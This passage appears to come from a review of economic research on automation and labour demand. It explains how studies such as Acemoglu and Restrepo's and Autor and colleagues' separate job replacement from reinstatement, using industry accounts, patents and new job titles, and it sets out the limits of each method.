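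### Jobs that appear somewhere else

Hötte and colleagues point out that a study limited to some firms or industries cannot capture reinstatement in the rest of the economy. For example, an insurer that automates its filing may need fewer clerks in one city while a software company hires programmers in another.

A study of American agriculture alone during its nineteenth-century mechanisation would have found a great deal of replacement and no reinstatement. Between about 1850 and 1870, as horse-powered reapers and harvesters replaced manual work, the labour share in agriculture fell from 33 to 17 per cent. In industry, the labour share rose from 47 per cent in 1850 to 55 per cent by 1890, which Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to new labour-intensive work, including factory jobs making farm equipment.

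To estimate what a technology did, researchers usually compare places or people that it affected with others that it did not, so a study that includes everybody has no comparison group. Suppose a technology destroys 100 jobs in one region and creates 60 in another, where firms build and maintain the machines. The country has lost 40 jobs. If a researcher treats the second region as unaffected and compares the two, the estimated loss is 160, because the comparison adds the 60 new jobs to the 100 lost.

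Competition between workers can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. Displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere and push down wages there, so the gap between affected and unaffected workers understates the damage. Acemoglu and colleagues call these changes "ripple effects". Their simple regressions leave these effects out, and estimating them requires a full model of the economy.

### Enough time

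A machine can take over a task on the day it starts running. New work usually takes longer to appear, because somebody has to think of it, firms have to organise it and people have to learn it. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) lists a mismatch between workers' skills and those the new technology requires among the factors that slow the adjustment. A study that covers only two or three years may therefore capture most of the replacement but little of the reinstatement.

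Orville and Wilbur Wright each gave their occupation as "Merchant, bicycle" in the 1900 census and "Inventor, aeroplane" in 1910. The Census Bureau did not add "Airplane designer" to its index until the 1950 edition, by which time enough people held the job to justify an entry. The MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports that 18 per cent of American workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970, which is an average increase of about 0.4 of a percentage point a year. A three-year study would therefore have to detect a change of roughly one point from all sources of new work together, and any one technology would account for a fraction of that.

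Waiting longer makes the technology's effect harder to isolate, because other things change too. Autor and colleagues found that new job titles appeared more slowly in occupations that faced competition from Chinese imports, and faster in those that gained customers as the population's age structure changed. Over forty years, much of the new work in the data may have little to do with the technology under study.

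### Instruments

Much of the empirical work relies on instruments, shift-share measures and event studies. These designs all address whether the technology or something else changed employment. For example, insurers that buy new software may already be growing and would have hired more people anyway.

An instrument is something that changes how much of the technology people use but has no other connection to the outcome. For example, a lottery might give some insurers a subsidy for software. If 60 per cent of the winners and 40 per cent of the losers then install the software, the subsidy led 20 in every 100 winners to install it. If employment is also 1 per cent lower among the winners than among the losers, the estimated effect on the firms that installed the software because of the subsidy is a 5 per cent fall in employment ($1/0.20$).

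The design requires an instrument that is unrelated to other causes of employment and affects employment only through the technology. If winners could spend the subsidy on salaries, the calculation would be wrong.

Even a perfect lottery would leave the two effects mixed. The 5 per cent is the net result of the insurer losing typists, hiring database administrators and perhaps selling more policies. Separating replacement from reinstatement requires at least two instruments that affect automation and new tasks in different proportions. Autor and colleagues attempt this by using breakthrough inventions to predict the flow of automation and augmentation patents two decades later.

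### Shift-share measures

Data on who uses a technology are often missing for towns or small regions. A shift-share measure fills the gap by combining national changes in each industry with the local mix of industries:

$$z_i=\sum_k s_{ik}\,g_k$$

Here $s_{ik}$ is industry $k$'s share of employment in place $i$, and $g_k$ is the national change in that industry. Suppose the number of robots per thousand workers rises by 10 in car making, by 1 in food processing and not at all elsewhere. A town with 30 per cent of its jobs in car making and 10 per cent in food processing scores 3.1. A town with 5 and 20 per cent of its jobs in those industries scores 0.7. These scores do not measure how many robots each town has.

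The same formula can serve as an instrument. *A practical guide to shift-share instruments* (Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel, 2024) explains the method using the best-known example, which comes from research on trade. To estimate how Chinese imports affected American regions, economists took the growth of each industry's Chinese imports in other countries and weighted it by the industry's share of local jobs. They did not rely on American import growth alone because it might partly reflect conditions in the United States.

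Borusyak and colleagues show that the design can rest on either the assumption that the national changes are as good as random across many industries or the assumption that places with different industries would have followed parallel trends without the technology. Both assumptions fail if, for example, car makers faced new foreign competition in the same years as they bought robots, because car towns would then have lost jobs for two reasons. If car making also gained new tasks in those years, a high score would reflect both replacement and reinstatement.

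### Event studies

An event study follows firms or workers for several years before and after an event, such as the installation of a new system, and compares them with others that had the event later or not at all. The result is usually a chart with one estimate for each year. Miller, in *An Introductory Guide to Event Study Models*, notes that the estimates for the years before the event work as a kind of placebo test. These estimates should be close to zero because the technology was not yet in place.

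The two main assumptions of an event study, according to Sun and Shapiro's *Linear Panel Event Studies*, are that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the event and that nobody changed their behaviour in anticipation of it. Sun and Shapiro warn that researchers cannot tell from the data which assumption has failed. If an insurer's clerical staff starts shrinking a year before the software arrives, the firm may already have been in decline, or its managers, expecting the software, may have stopped replacing typists who left.

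The chart would show the same recovery in employment whether the added jobs were for database administrators, whose tasks are new, or for claims investigators doing the old work for more customers. A dip followed by a recovery is therefore not enough to show that replacement was followed by reinstatement.

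## Industry accounts: inferring both effects from labour's share of income

American industry accounts give each industry's value added and total pay for every year since 1947. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo used these accounts to estimate replacement and reinstatement across the economy without observing tasks directly. They started with the growth of the national wage bill, subtracted the growth they could model without a change in tasks, and treated the remainder as the net effect of automation and new tasks.

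### From the wage bill to the change in tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo divide the wage bill by the population, so that demand for labour does not appear to grow merely because the country has more people. Growth in the wage bill per person then has four parts:

$$\Delta\ln\left(\frac{\text{wage bill}}{\text{population}}\right)=\text{productivity}+\text{composition}+\text{substitution}+\text{task content}$$

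The productivity effect here is the growth of value added per person. If labour's share of income stayed constant, the wage bill per person would grow at this rate. The measure includes growth from every source, not just automation.

The composition effect comes from shifts between industries with different labour shares, like the shift from electricity to insurance in the earlier example. To calculate it, Acemoglu and Restrepo let each industry's weight in the economy change but hold its labour share constant.

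That leaves changes in the labour share within industries. For industry $i$, the model gives approximately

$$\Delta\ln s_i=(1-\sigma)(1-s_i)\left(\Delta\ln w_i-\Delta\ln r_i-g_i\right)+\text{change in task content}$$

Here $s_i$ is the industry's labour share, $w_i$ its wage, $r_i$ its rental price of capital, and $g_i$ the growth of labour's general productivity relative to capital's. The first term is the substitution effect, which raises the labour share when $\sigma$ is below 1 and labour becomes more expensive relative to capital.

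Acemoglu and Restrepo set $\sigma$ to 0.8. They assume that labour's general productivity grew faster than capital's by 2 per cent a year before 1987 and 1.5 per cent a year afterwards.

Suppose an industry's labour share falls from 60 to 57 per cent over five years, a proportional fall of 5.1 per cent. Over the same period, wages rise by 15 per cent, the rental price of capital rises by 2.5 per cent, and $g$ adds up to 7.5 per cent. After allowing for productivity, labour has therefore become 5 per cent more expensive relative to capital. The substitution effect is $0.2\times0.4\times5=0.4$ per cent. With no change in tasks, the labour share would have risen by 0.4 per cent, so the estimated change in task content is −5.5 per cent.

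The choice of elasticity makes little difference in this example. The answer would be −5.1 per cent with $\sigma$ at 1 and −5.9 per cent with $\sigma$ at 0.6. Acemoglu and Restrepo also got similar results for the whole economy with other elasticities and values of $g$.

To get a national figure, they weight each industry's change in task content by its share of the wage bill. Their data cover 61 private industries from 1987 to 2017. For 1947–1987 they have 58 industries, which they merge into 43 to match the available data on capital.

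### Splitting the net change in two

This procedure gives one number per industry, so it runs into the identification problem described earlier. Acemoglu and Restrepo get round it by assuming that over any five years an industry either automates or adds new tasks, but does not do both. They average each industry's change in task content over five years. A negative average then counts entirely as replacement, and a positive one entirely as reinstatement:

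$$\text{replacement}=\sum_i \ell_i\,\min\{0,\bar c_i\}\qquad \text{reinstatement}=\sum_i \ell_i\,\max\{0,\bar c_i\}$$

where $\bar c_i$ is the five-year average and $\ell_i$ is the industry's share of the national wage bill.

The assumption is unrealistic for an industry like insurance, where the same computers took over typing and created work for database administrators. If replacement lowers labour demand in an industry by 1.0 per cent and new tasks raise it by 0.8 per cent, the accounts show only the net fall of 0.2 per cent. The rule then gives an estimate of 0.2 per cent for replacement and zero for reinstatement. The table adds a second imaginary industry with the same wage bill.

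| | True replacement | True reinstatement | Estimated replacement | Estimated reinstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | −1.0% | +0.8% | −0.2% | 0 |
| Health care | −0.3% | +0.9% | 0 | +0.6% |
| Both together | −0.65% | +0.85% | −0.1% | +0.3% |

The net change of +0.2 per cent is correct, but both gross changes are far too small. As long as the net figure for each industry is right, the rule can underestimate but not overestimate replacement and reinstatement.

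The size of the error depends on how finely the data divide time and industries. When Acemoglu and Restrepo used yearly changes instead of five-year averages, both effects came out larger, because gains for labour in one year no longer cancelled losses in another within the same industry. Some of the yearly changes must come from noise in the accounts or from the business cycle, which is a reason to average over several years. Both methods showed similar trends over time.

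### Results for the United States

The estimates are average effects on labour demand per year:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Net change in task content | −0.01% | −0.35% |

A net loss of 0.35 per cent a year adds up to about 10 per cent over thirty years. Growth in labour demand slowed over that period and almost stopped in its last two decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slowdown to faster replacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

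The change in the net figure is better supported than the claim that automation sped up. Suppose true replacement in insurance stays at 1.0 per cent a year while true reinstatement drops from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent. Estimated replacement then rises from 0.2 to 0.7 per cent, even though firms are automating no faster. Similarly, faster automation in an industry that is still gaining tasks on balance would look like a fall in reinstatement. The table could therefore reflect more automation, fewer new tasks, or both.

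The later data also divide the economy into more industries, which by itself would tend to raise both estimates. This may explain some of the increase in replacement, but it can't explain the fall in reinstatement.

Labour demand fell most in manufacturing. According to Acemoglu and Restrepo, replacement reduced it by 1.1 per cent a year between 1987 and 2017, or 33 per cent in total. Falling prices of manufactured goods relative to other goods reduced it by 40 per cent. Factories had been producing about 3 per cent more each year since 1947, but because their goods became cheaper, the income available to pay workers grew much more slowly than output. Automation therefore explains only part of the fall in the manufacturing wage bill.

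### Checks against robots, routine jobs and new job titles

If the estimates reflect changes in tasks, task content should have fallen most in industries that automated heavily and least in those with a lot of new work. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared their estimates for the 61 industries with several separate measures of automation and of new work.

An industry's task content fell by a further 1.4 per cent between 1987 and 2017 for every additional robot per thousand workers. Task content was also 3.9 per cent lower for every additional 10 percentage points in the share of an industry's jobs that were routine in 1990. In a separate sample of 148 narrowly defined manufacturing industries, task content fell further where more firms had reported using technologies such as computer-controlled machinery and automatic storage systems.

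By contrast, each percentage-point increase in the share of new job titles in an industry's occupations was associated with a 1.6 per cent rise in task content. Task content also grew more in industries whose workers had reported more "emerging tasks", meaning tasks not yet in the official description of their occupation.

Most of these relationships held when Acemoglu and Restrepo compared manufacturing industries only with each other, and did the same for non-manufacturing industries. But the relationship for routine jobs weakened to 2.4 per cent per 10 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. No single measure accounted for more than 18 per cent of the variation between industries.

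The signs all match the model's predictions, which would be surprising if the estimates were unrelated to tasks. But the comparison tests only the net change, so it cannot show whether the split between replacement and reinstatement is right. Much of the variation is also unexplained, so other causes could play a large part.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also tested whether a general rise in labour's productivity, with no change in tasks, could explain the fall in the labour share. Such a rise lowers the share when $\sigma$ is below 1, but only weakly. In the example industry of the task model, with fixed amounts of labour and capital, labour would have to become 2.3 times as productive to bring its share down from 60 to 55 per cent, which would raise output by about 60 per cent. A similar calculation by Acemoglu and Restrepo for the whole economy implied productivity growth several times what the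 United States has had since 1947.

### The mechanisation of American farms

The rule works best when replacement and reinstatement happen in different industries, because the two effects then don't cancel out within an industry. The mechanisation of American agriculture in the nineteenth century is close to such a case. The labour share in agriculture fell by about half between 1850 and 1870, and the labour share in industry rose over the following decades (see the previous section).

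The shift of activity from farms to factories also raised the demand for labour through the composition effect, which does not require new tasks. In the early 1900s, wages made up about 18 per cent of income in agriculture and 47 per cent in the economy as a whole, so when value added moved off the farm, a larger share of it went to workers, on average.

These figures leave out the income of farmers and business owners, some of which was payment for their own work. Counting that part as labour income raises the labour share to 45–55 per cent in agriculture and to 70 per cent in the whole economy. This narrows the gap between the two from 29 percentage points to 15–25, and so shrinks the composition effect. The labour share still moves in opposite directions in the two sectors, because owners' income was a roughly constant proportion of each sector's income throughout the period.

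The case shows that an economy can mechanise its largest sector while labour's share of income rises in others. It is weaker evidence that mechanisation caused the rise, because American industry might have grown and created new work in those decades even without the reaper.

### Other causes of a falling labour share

The method attributes to changes in tasks any change in an industry's labour share that the substitution effect does not explain. Acemoglu and Restrepo say the critical assumption is that the labour share equals the percentage by which output would rise if the firm used 1 per cent more labour. Several developments since the 1980s could have made this assumption false or lowered the labour share in some other way.

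**Markups.** A markup is the gap between a product's price and the cost of producing one more unit. Suppose the firms in the example industry have been selling at cost, but then face less competition and raise their prices to 9 per cent above cost. The labour share drops from 60 to 55 per cent because more of each sale goes to profit, even though no task has moved between labour and capital.

The accounts cannot show the difference, because they calculate capital's income as value added minus labour costs, so profit from weak competition appears as a higher rental price of capital. If the amounts of labour and capital are unchanged and there is no difference in productivity growth, the formula attributes only a fifth of the fall in labour's share to substitution and the rest to changes in tasks. It would therefore show about 7 per cent replacement even in an industry that had not automated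 anything.

The test of general productivity cannot rule out higher markups, because markups can rise without productivity growth. However, output and productivity grew faster in industries where the estimated changes in task content, positive or negative, were larger. Higher markups alone should have led firms to produce less, so they are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But firms that automate successfully may also gain the power to charge more, and then the labour share falls for both reasons.

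**Employer power over wages.** An employer with few local competitors can pay workers less than they add to output. If that power grows and pay drops from $40 to $36 an hour for work that still adds $40, labour's share falls by 10 per cent with no change in tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that their method allows for some imperfections in the labour market. For example, the formula still holds if a union negotiates a high wage and the firm then hires as many people as it can profitably employ at that wage. It fails when employers keep wages low by hiring fewer people than they profitably could, which is what economists usually mean by employer power.

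**Offshoring.** Suppose an American insurer has value added of $10 million and a wage bill of $6 million. It closes a claims office that cost $1 million in wages and buys the same service from a foreign supplier for $0.8 million. Value added falls to $9.2 million and the wage bill to $5 million, so the labour share drops from 60 to about 54 per cent, even though workers abroad, not machines, have taken over the tasks.

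When Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for offshoring, Chinese imports and the difference between manufacturing and other industries, the estimate for robots fell from 1.4 to 1.1 per cent, while the estimate for new job titles hardly changed. They also found a great deal of change in task content that was unrelated to offshoring. This is good evidence that offshoring does not account for the link with automation. However, the 0.70 per cent still includes any effect of offshoring, because it is a total for all causes.

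Industry accounts add all firms together, so they don't show when dominant firms with low labour shares gain market share. For example, the insurance industry might have one group of firms with a labour share of 65 per cent and another with 45 per cent. If the second group grows from a quarter to half of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share falls from 60 to 55 per cent, even though no firm has changed how it works. The composition effect captures shifts between industries but not within them, so the method counts the fall as replacement.

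Whether that is a mistake depends on why the growing firms pay labour such a small share of their income. If they run on software that does what clerks do elsewhere, their growth moves tasks from people to machines, but not if the reason is a famous brand and high prices. Industry data cannot show which is more common, which is one reason to look at individual firms.

**Mismeasured capital.** Statisticians estimate the capital stock by adding up past investment and subtracting wear and obsolescence. They may miss some capital, such as software that a firm writes for itself. If they underestimate the growth of capital by 10 per cent, the formula understates replacement by about 0.8 per cent when the labour share is 60 per cent. Such errors matter less than markups, because with $\sigma$ at 0.8 the amount of capital has little influence on the labour share. The results were similar when Acemoglu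 and Restrepo included the income of the self-employed, which is hard to divide between pay and profit.

Comparing groups of workers is another way to test the rival explanations. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute between 50 and 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to falling relative wages among groups that had specialised in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries. The relationship held after they controlled for market power and the decline of unions. This helps answer the objection about markups, because higher markups alone would not obviously make routine workers fall behind their colleagues in the same industry. However, the finding concerns relative wages and does not show how much of the national fall in labour's share came from automation.

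### Productivity growth and its effects on other industries

Economists can repeat the wage bill decomposition wherever suitable industry accounts exist. *Automation and Labor Demand in European Countries* (Labaj and Vitaloš, 2020) applies it to Europe. *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing?* (Autor and Salomons, 2018) instead starts from the technology and follows its effects through the economy, covering 28 industries in 19 rich countries between 1970 and 2007.

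Autor and Salomons measured technology by total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after allowing for growth in labour and capital. An industry's productivity is calculated using its labour share, so comparing the two directly could show a correlation even if technology had no effect on the labour share. They therefore replaced each industry's own figure with the average for the same industry in the other countries. For German car making, for example, they used average productivity growth in the other countries' car making.

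When an industry's productivity grew by an extra 2.6 per cent, its employment fell by about 1 per cent relative to other industries over the next five years. Its output rose by about 1.2 per cent, and its labour share fell by roughly half a per cent. These estimates compare industries within the same broad sector, such as manufacturing or high-tech services.

Autor and Salomons then added three kinds of effects on the rest of the economy. Cheaper or better inputs can help an industry's customers expand, and its suppliers may receive more or fewer orders. Higher productivity also raises national income, which people spend on the output of every industry. For the labour share, they also added shifts between industries. The table gives the estimated effects as average percentage changes per year, and the columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

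| Where the effect occurs | Employment | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| The industry whose productivity rises | −0.22 | −0.14 |
| Its customers | +0.35 | −0.01 |
| Its suppliers | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| All industries, through higher national income | +0.30 | −0.02 |
| Shifts between industries | not applicable | −0.05 |
| Net effect | +0.48 | −0.27 |

Over 37 years, productivity growth on net raised employment by about 18 per cent and lowered the labour share by about 10 per cent, or 6 percentage points from an average of 67. It created more jobs than it destroyed, but nothing elsewhere in the economy offset the fall in the labour share.

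The estimate for national income is the least reliable. Autor and Salomons based it on how much employment rises when the rest of a country's economy grows, without controlling for differences between countries or years. Economic growth may raise employment, but a growing population or a recovery from recession also raises both. Without the national income channel, the net effect on employment would still be positive, at 0.18 per cent a year, mostly because of jobs in customer industries.

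The amount of reinstatement in these results depends on the definition used. Hötte and colleagues would count many of the jobs in customer industries, whereas Acemoglu and Restrepo would count only those with new tasks. Such jobs should have raised the labour share, but the estimates show no sign of a net rise.

The study also cannot isolate the replacement effect. Total factor productivity rises when software takes over filing, when a firm finds valuable new work for people, and when an existing machine runs faster. The fall of 0.14 per cent a year is therefore an average over all these kinds of progress. If new tasks raised the labour share in the same industries, the loss from automation was larger than that. Autor and Salomons repeated the industry comparison with patents in place of productivity and got broadly similar but much less precise results. Patents have the same drawback unless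 someone sorts them by what the inventions do.

The average also combines two different periods. In the 1970s, industries with faster productivity growth did not lose labour share relative to others. From the 1980s they did, and the relationship then stayed about the same. Autor and Salomons suggest that productivity growth began to come from technologies that displace labour more. Their finding matches the weaker position of labour after 1987 that Acemoglu and Restrepo found with a different method and a narrower set of countries.

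Productivity growth explains the 2000s much less well. The labour share fell by 0.86 per cent a year in that decade, over three times as fast as in the 1990s, while Autor and Salomons' main model predicts a fall of only 0.23 per cent a year. Because productivity growth had slowed, the model predicts a smaller fall than it does for the 1980s. Some of the gap between the observed and predicted falls is due to the growth of real estate, which pays very little of its income to workers. Excluding real estate reduces the observed fall to 0.64 per cent a year.

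So-so technologies could explain more of it, because they lower the labour share but barely raise measured productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo's method would count them as replacement, and Autor and Salomons' would mostly miss them. Rising markups would also produce a falling labour share and slow productivity growth, so researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart from industry accounts alone.

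## New job titles and patents: measuring reinstatement directly

Economists who use industry accounts infer reinstatement from rises in labour's share of income that the model cannot otherwise explain. Others look for new work directly, by searching official lists of job titles for jobs missing from earlier editions. They then use patents to test whether technology created those jobs.

### Finding new job titles

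The method of counting new job titles comes from Lin's *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work* (2009), a working paper that became a journal article in 2011. Lin compared successive editions of two official catalogues. The 1977 edition of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, in which the US Department of Labor described the tasks of each job, had 12,695 titles, of which 1,152 were new since 1965. The 1991 edition had 830 new titles. For the 1990s, Lin used the Census Bureau's index, which gained 840 titles.

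Some entries that look new are old jobs under new names. Lin used official conversion tables to remove 310 of these from the 1991 list. Broad occupational categories would be a worse guide to new work, because statisticians also split them for convenience. For example, the Census Bureau put lawyers and judges in separate categories because employment grew during the 1960s, though neither job was new.

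Public census data give each worker's broad occupation but not the detailed title. Lin therefore assumed that every title within an occupation has the same number of workers:

$$\text{workers in new titles}=\frac{\text{new titles in the occupation}}{\text{all titles in the occupation}}\times\text{workers in the occupation}$$

If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new, the formula assigns 5 per cent of its workers to new work. In 2000 the occupation with the largest share of new titles was "network systems and data communication analysts", where 29 of the 30 titles were new, including web designer. Lin estimated that 8.5 per cent of workers in 1980 had jobs that the 1965 catalogue did not list. The share was 8.2 per cent in 1990 for jobs new since 1977, and 4.4 per cent in 2000 for jobs new since 1990. The catalogues and intervals differ, so the lower figure for 2000 does not show that new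 work was becoming rarer.

Autor and colleagues extended the method to 1940 to 2018 using the census index alone. Census coders sort the job descriptions that people write on their forms under roughly 35,000 standard titles. When coders repeatedly find a job that fits none of them, they report it to managers, who decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared each edition with the previous one and discarded titles that only reworded existing ones. For example, they did not count "software applications developer" as new because the index already had "software developer".

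"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" estimates that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production jobs. Until 1980, new work appeared in much the same occupations as existing work, including many middle-paid factory and clerical jobs. After 1980, new work for graduates shifted towards the professions, while new work for people without a college education shifted mainly towards low-paid personal and health services.

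Many of the people who hold the new titles would otherwise have worked under an older one, so the 60 per cent is not an estimate of how many jobs exist only because of the new titles.

### Matching patents to occupations

To find out whether technology leads to new job titles, researchers need to know which inventions affect which jobs. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes how Webb (2020) matched AI patents to occupations. Webb found the patents by searching for terms such as "neural network", then extracted verb-noun pairs from their titles, such as "diagnose" and "disease". An occupation counts as exposed to AI if its task description contains similar pairs.

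Patents and job descriptions often use different words for the same thing. Kogan and colleagues (2021) dealt with this using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with related meanings have similar lists. A patent about quantifying something can then match a job that involves research.

Webb and Kogan and colleagues looked for inventions that might replace workers. Autor and colleagues used the same technique to look for inventions that might create work for them as well. For each occupation they assembled two texts. One describes its tasks, taken from the 1939 or 1977 Dictionary of Occupational Titles. The other consists of the occupation's titles in the census index, which indicate what its workers produce. They then represented each patent $p$ and each occupational text $j$ by a weighted average of its word embeddings, $v_p$ and $v_j$, and calculated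 how similar the two were:

$$\text{similarity}(p,j)=\frac{v_p\cdot v_j}{\lVert v_p\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

In each decade they kept the most similar 15 per cent of pairs. A patent matched to an occupation's tasks counts as automation, and one matched to its job titles counts as augmentation. An occupation's exposure to either is the logarithm of its number of matched patents, with often-cited patents counting for more.

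A 1999 patent for a "Method of strengthening and repairing fingernails" counts as augmentation for personal appearance workers, whose titles include "Technician, fingernail". A 1976 patent for an "Automatic mail processing apparatus" counts as automation for mail handlers. Other matches fit the task model less well. A 1979 patent for a "Wash-and-wear coat" counts as automation for laundry and dry-cleaning workers. No machine took over these workers' tasks, but they may well have lost work because their customers had less to clean.

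The method keeps 15 per cent of pairs in every decade for both kinds of match, so it is good for ranking occupations by exposure but much less useful for measuring whether inventors as a whole have turned from augmentation to automation.

The analysis also uses the job titles twice, to measure new work and to match patents to occupations. Suppose the Census Bureau adds "Solar photovoltaic electrician" to the index. Patents for solar panels may then match that occupation because of the new title, and would seem to have predicted the title. Autor and colleagues checked for this by removing each decade's new titles before matching the patents, and got similar results.

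### Which patents lead to new titles

Autor and colleagues then estimated how the number of new titles in occupation $j$ during decade $t$ depends on its exposure to both kinds of patent:

$$\ln E[\text{new titles}_{jt}]=\beta_1\,\text{augmentation}_{jt}+\beta_2\,\text{automation}_{jt}+\text{controls}$$

The controls include the occupation's size, since a large occupation is likely to gain more titles anyway. Within the same broad group, an occupation with 10 per cent more exposure to augmentation patents gained titles about 2.1 per cent faster over a decade. Exposure to automation patents also predicted new titles when augmentation patents were left out of the equation, but this was because occupations exposed to one kind tend to be exposed to the other. With both included, the estimate for automation was close to zero.

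That result partly reflects how the index works. The Bureau rarely deletes titles, so an occupation that lost half its tasks would keep its old titles, and automation could at most slow the arrival of new ones.

Growing demand for electricians could both attract inventors to the field and lead to new specialities, even if the inventions did not create the specialities. To address this, Autor and colleagues used breakthrough patents from two decades earlier as instruments. They identified these patents with a measure that Kelly and colleagues developed in 2021. A patent ranks highly on it if it has little in common with patents from the previous five years and a lot in common with those from the following ten. Autor and colleagues used the top tenth of patents in each decade.

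A breakthrough tends to lead to further inventions in its field. Across 119 technology classes, 10 per cent more breakthroughs were followed two decades later by about 4 per cent more patents, holding constant the number of other earlier patents. The number of patents in a class had almost no relationship with its breakthroughs a decade later, so breakthroughs did not simply occur in fields where patenting was already increasing.

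Autor and colleagues matched these early breakthroughs to occupations and recorded whether each occupation was above or below the median for augmentation breakthroughs and for automation breakthroughs. Over the whole period, each kind of breakthrough predicted later patents of the same kind but not of the other. The researchers could therefore estimate the two effects separately, even though the two exposures are strongly correlated.

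The design assumes that a breakthrough affects jobs twenty years later only through the patents that followed it. The assumption fails if firms are still installing the original invention. The estimated effect of the later patents would then include some of the original invention's effect.

### Effects on employment

Autor and colleagues also estimated how the two kinds of patent affect employment and the wage bill. The table shows the change over a decade associated with 10 per cent more exposure.

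| Outcome | Augmentation | Automation |
|---|---|---|
| New titles, without instruments | +2.1% | +0.2% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| New titles, with instruments | +2.0% | +0.4% (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Employment, without instruments | +0.14% | −0.10% |
| Employment, with instruments | +0.36% | −0.42% |
| Wage bill, adjusted for changes in the workforce, with instruments | +0.44% | −0.39% |

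The opposite signs for employment help answer one objection to the results on new titles, that the automation measure might just be a less accurate measure of augmentation. If it were, it should also have predicted rising employment.

The estimated effects on employment are several times larger with instruments. Autor and colleagues think this is because matching by text is imprecise, which biases the simpler estimates towards zero. The instrumented estimates also have wider margins of error.

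Augmentation raised the wage bill by more than it raised employment, so it seems to have raised pay as well. The adjustment matters because shrinking occupations tend to keep their more experienced workers, which can keep average pay from falling even if the occupation pays any given worker less.

The employment estimates do not rely on a count of new titles, though the titles in the index still determine which patents count as augmentation. Besides reinstatement and replacement, the estimates can also include changes in demand for existing work. An invention that makes solar panels cheaper may create specialised work for electricians and also bring them more ordinary wiring. Both add to the 0.36 per cent rise, but in Acemoglu and Restrepo's terms only the specialised work is reinstatement. Similarly, the 0.42 per cent fall is the replacement effect minus any employment gained from extra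 demand for the occupation's cheaper output.

The estimates also compare occupations within the same industry. If automation lowers costs and the whole industry hires more people, the comparison leaves out that gain. If displaced mail handlers become bookkeepers, the gap between the two occupations widens by more than the number of jobs lost. The estimates therefore show which occupations grow relative to others, so adding them up would not give the net effect of technology on national employment.

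### Before and after 1980

Autor and colleagues split the data at 1980 and found that augmentation had a smaller effect in the later period, while automation had a larger one. The table again shows the change over a decade for 10 per cent more exposure.

| Outcome | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of augmentation on new titles, with instruments | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Effect of augmentation on employment, with instruments | +0.52% | +0.28% |
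| Effect of augmentation on employment, without instruments | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Effect of automation on employment, with instruments | −0.28% | −0.51% |
| Effect of automation on employment, without instruments | −0.03% | −0.20% |

The instruments are weaker before 1980. Economists measure their strength with an F-statistic and often treat a value below 10 as a sign of weakness. For new titles, the values were about 8 for augmentation and 11 for automation before 1980, compared with 41 and 30 afterwards. The instruments are stronger in the employment data, which divide occupations by industry, but the early estimates are still imprecise. The effect of augmentation on employment before 1980 could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 1 per cent, and the effect of automation could be zero.

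The instrumented estimates alone therefore cannot establish that either effect changed. The estimates without instruments are more precise and show the same pattern, but they are more open to the objection that demand drives both patents and jobs. The pattern agrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding from industry accounts that replacement grew and reinstatement weakened after 1987. Their finding is useful support because industry accounts contain no information about patents or job titles.

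Even a real change in these figures would be ambiguous, because they measure the effect of a 10 per cent increase in patents, and a typical patent in 1950 may have mattered more or less than one in 2000. Autor and colleagues say their measures are too new to settle whether automation has accelerated.

### How many people work in new titles

In 2026 the same four economists tested Lin's formula in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, a discussion paper from the IZA@LISER Network of labour economists. They gained access to the job descriptions that individual workers had written on their census forms in 1940 and 1950, and in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey, from 2011 to 2023. The survey data cover about 18 million workers. A program matched each description to the most similar index title within the worker's occupation, which let the economists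 count the people in new titles directly.

By direct count, 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 had job titles added since 1970, while Lin's formula gives 32.8 per cent. The formula overestimates the share in sales (45 per cent, compared with 7 per cent by direct count) and underestimates it in health services (43 per cent, compared with 54 per cent). For technicians, the two figures are almost the same.

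The overestimate probably arises because a new title starts with few workers, but the formula gives it a full share of the occupation as soon as it enters the index. Lin had tested the formula on a 1971 survey and found the opposite, that new titles had slightly more workers than old ones. But fewer than a third of the catalogue's titles appeared in that survey, so the recent count is better evidence.

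The direct count may be somewhat too low. The economists treated doubtful matches as old work and reclassified vague new titles as old because these attracted too many matches. These choices are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

This makes the 60 per cent figure for 2018 doubtful, because it relies on the same formula. If the formula overstated new work since 1940 by as much as it did new work since 1970, the true share would be about a third. The error is probably smaller, since titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had much longer to gain workers, but no direct count covers the whole period.

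Acemoglu and colleagues also gave every new title the same weight, so the problem affects their estimate that American workers gained slightly more tasks from new work than they lost to automation between 1980 and 2016. An overestimate much smaller than the one in the 2026 comparison would turn that net gain into a loss.

Counts for single decades are even less reliable. The Census Bureau added few titles in its 1990 and 2010 editions, which the economists attribute to the bureau's administrative priorities rather than a shortage of new work.

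### New titles without new technology

The Census Bureau added "Tattooer" to its index in 1950, "Conference planner" in 1990 and "Sommelier" in 2010. People had done these jobs before, but too few to justify an entry. When a country grows richer and more of its restaurants employ someone to look after the wine, "Sommelier" can appear in the index without any new technology or task. Some of these jobs come from what Hötte and colleagues call the real income effect.

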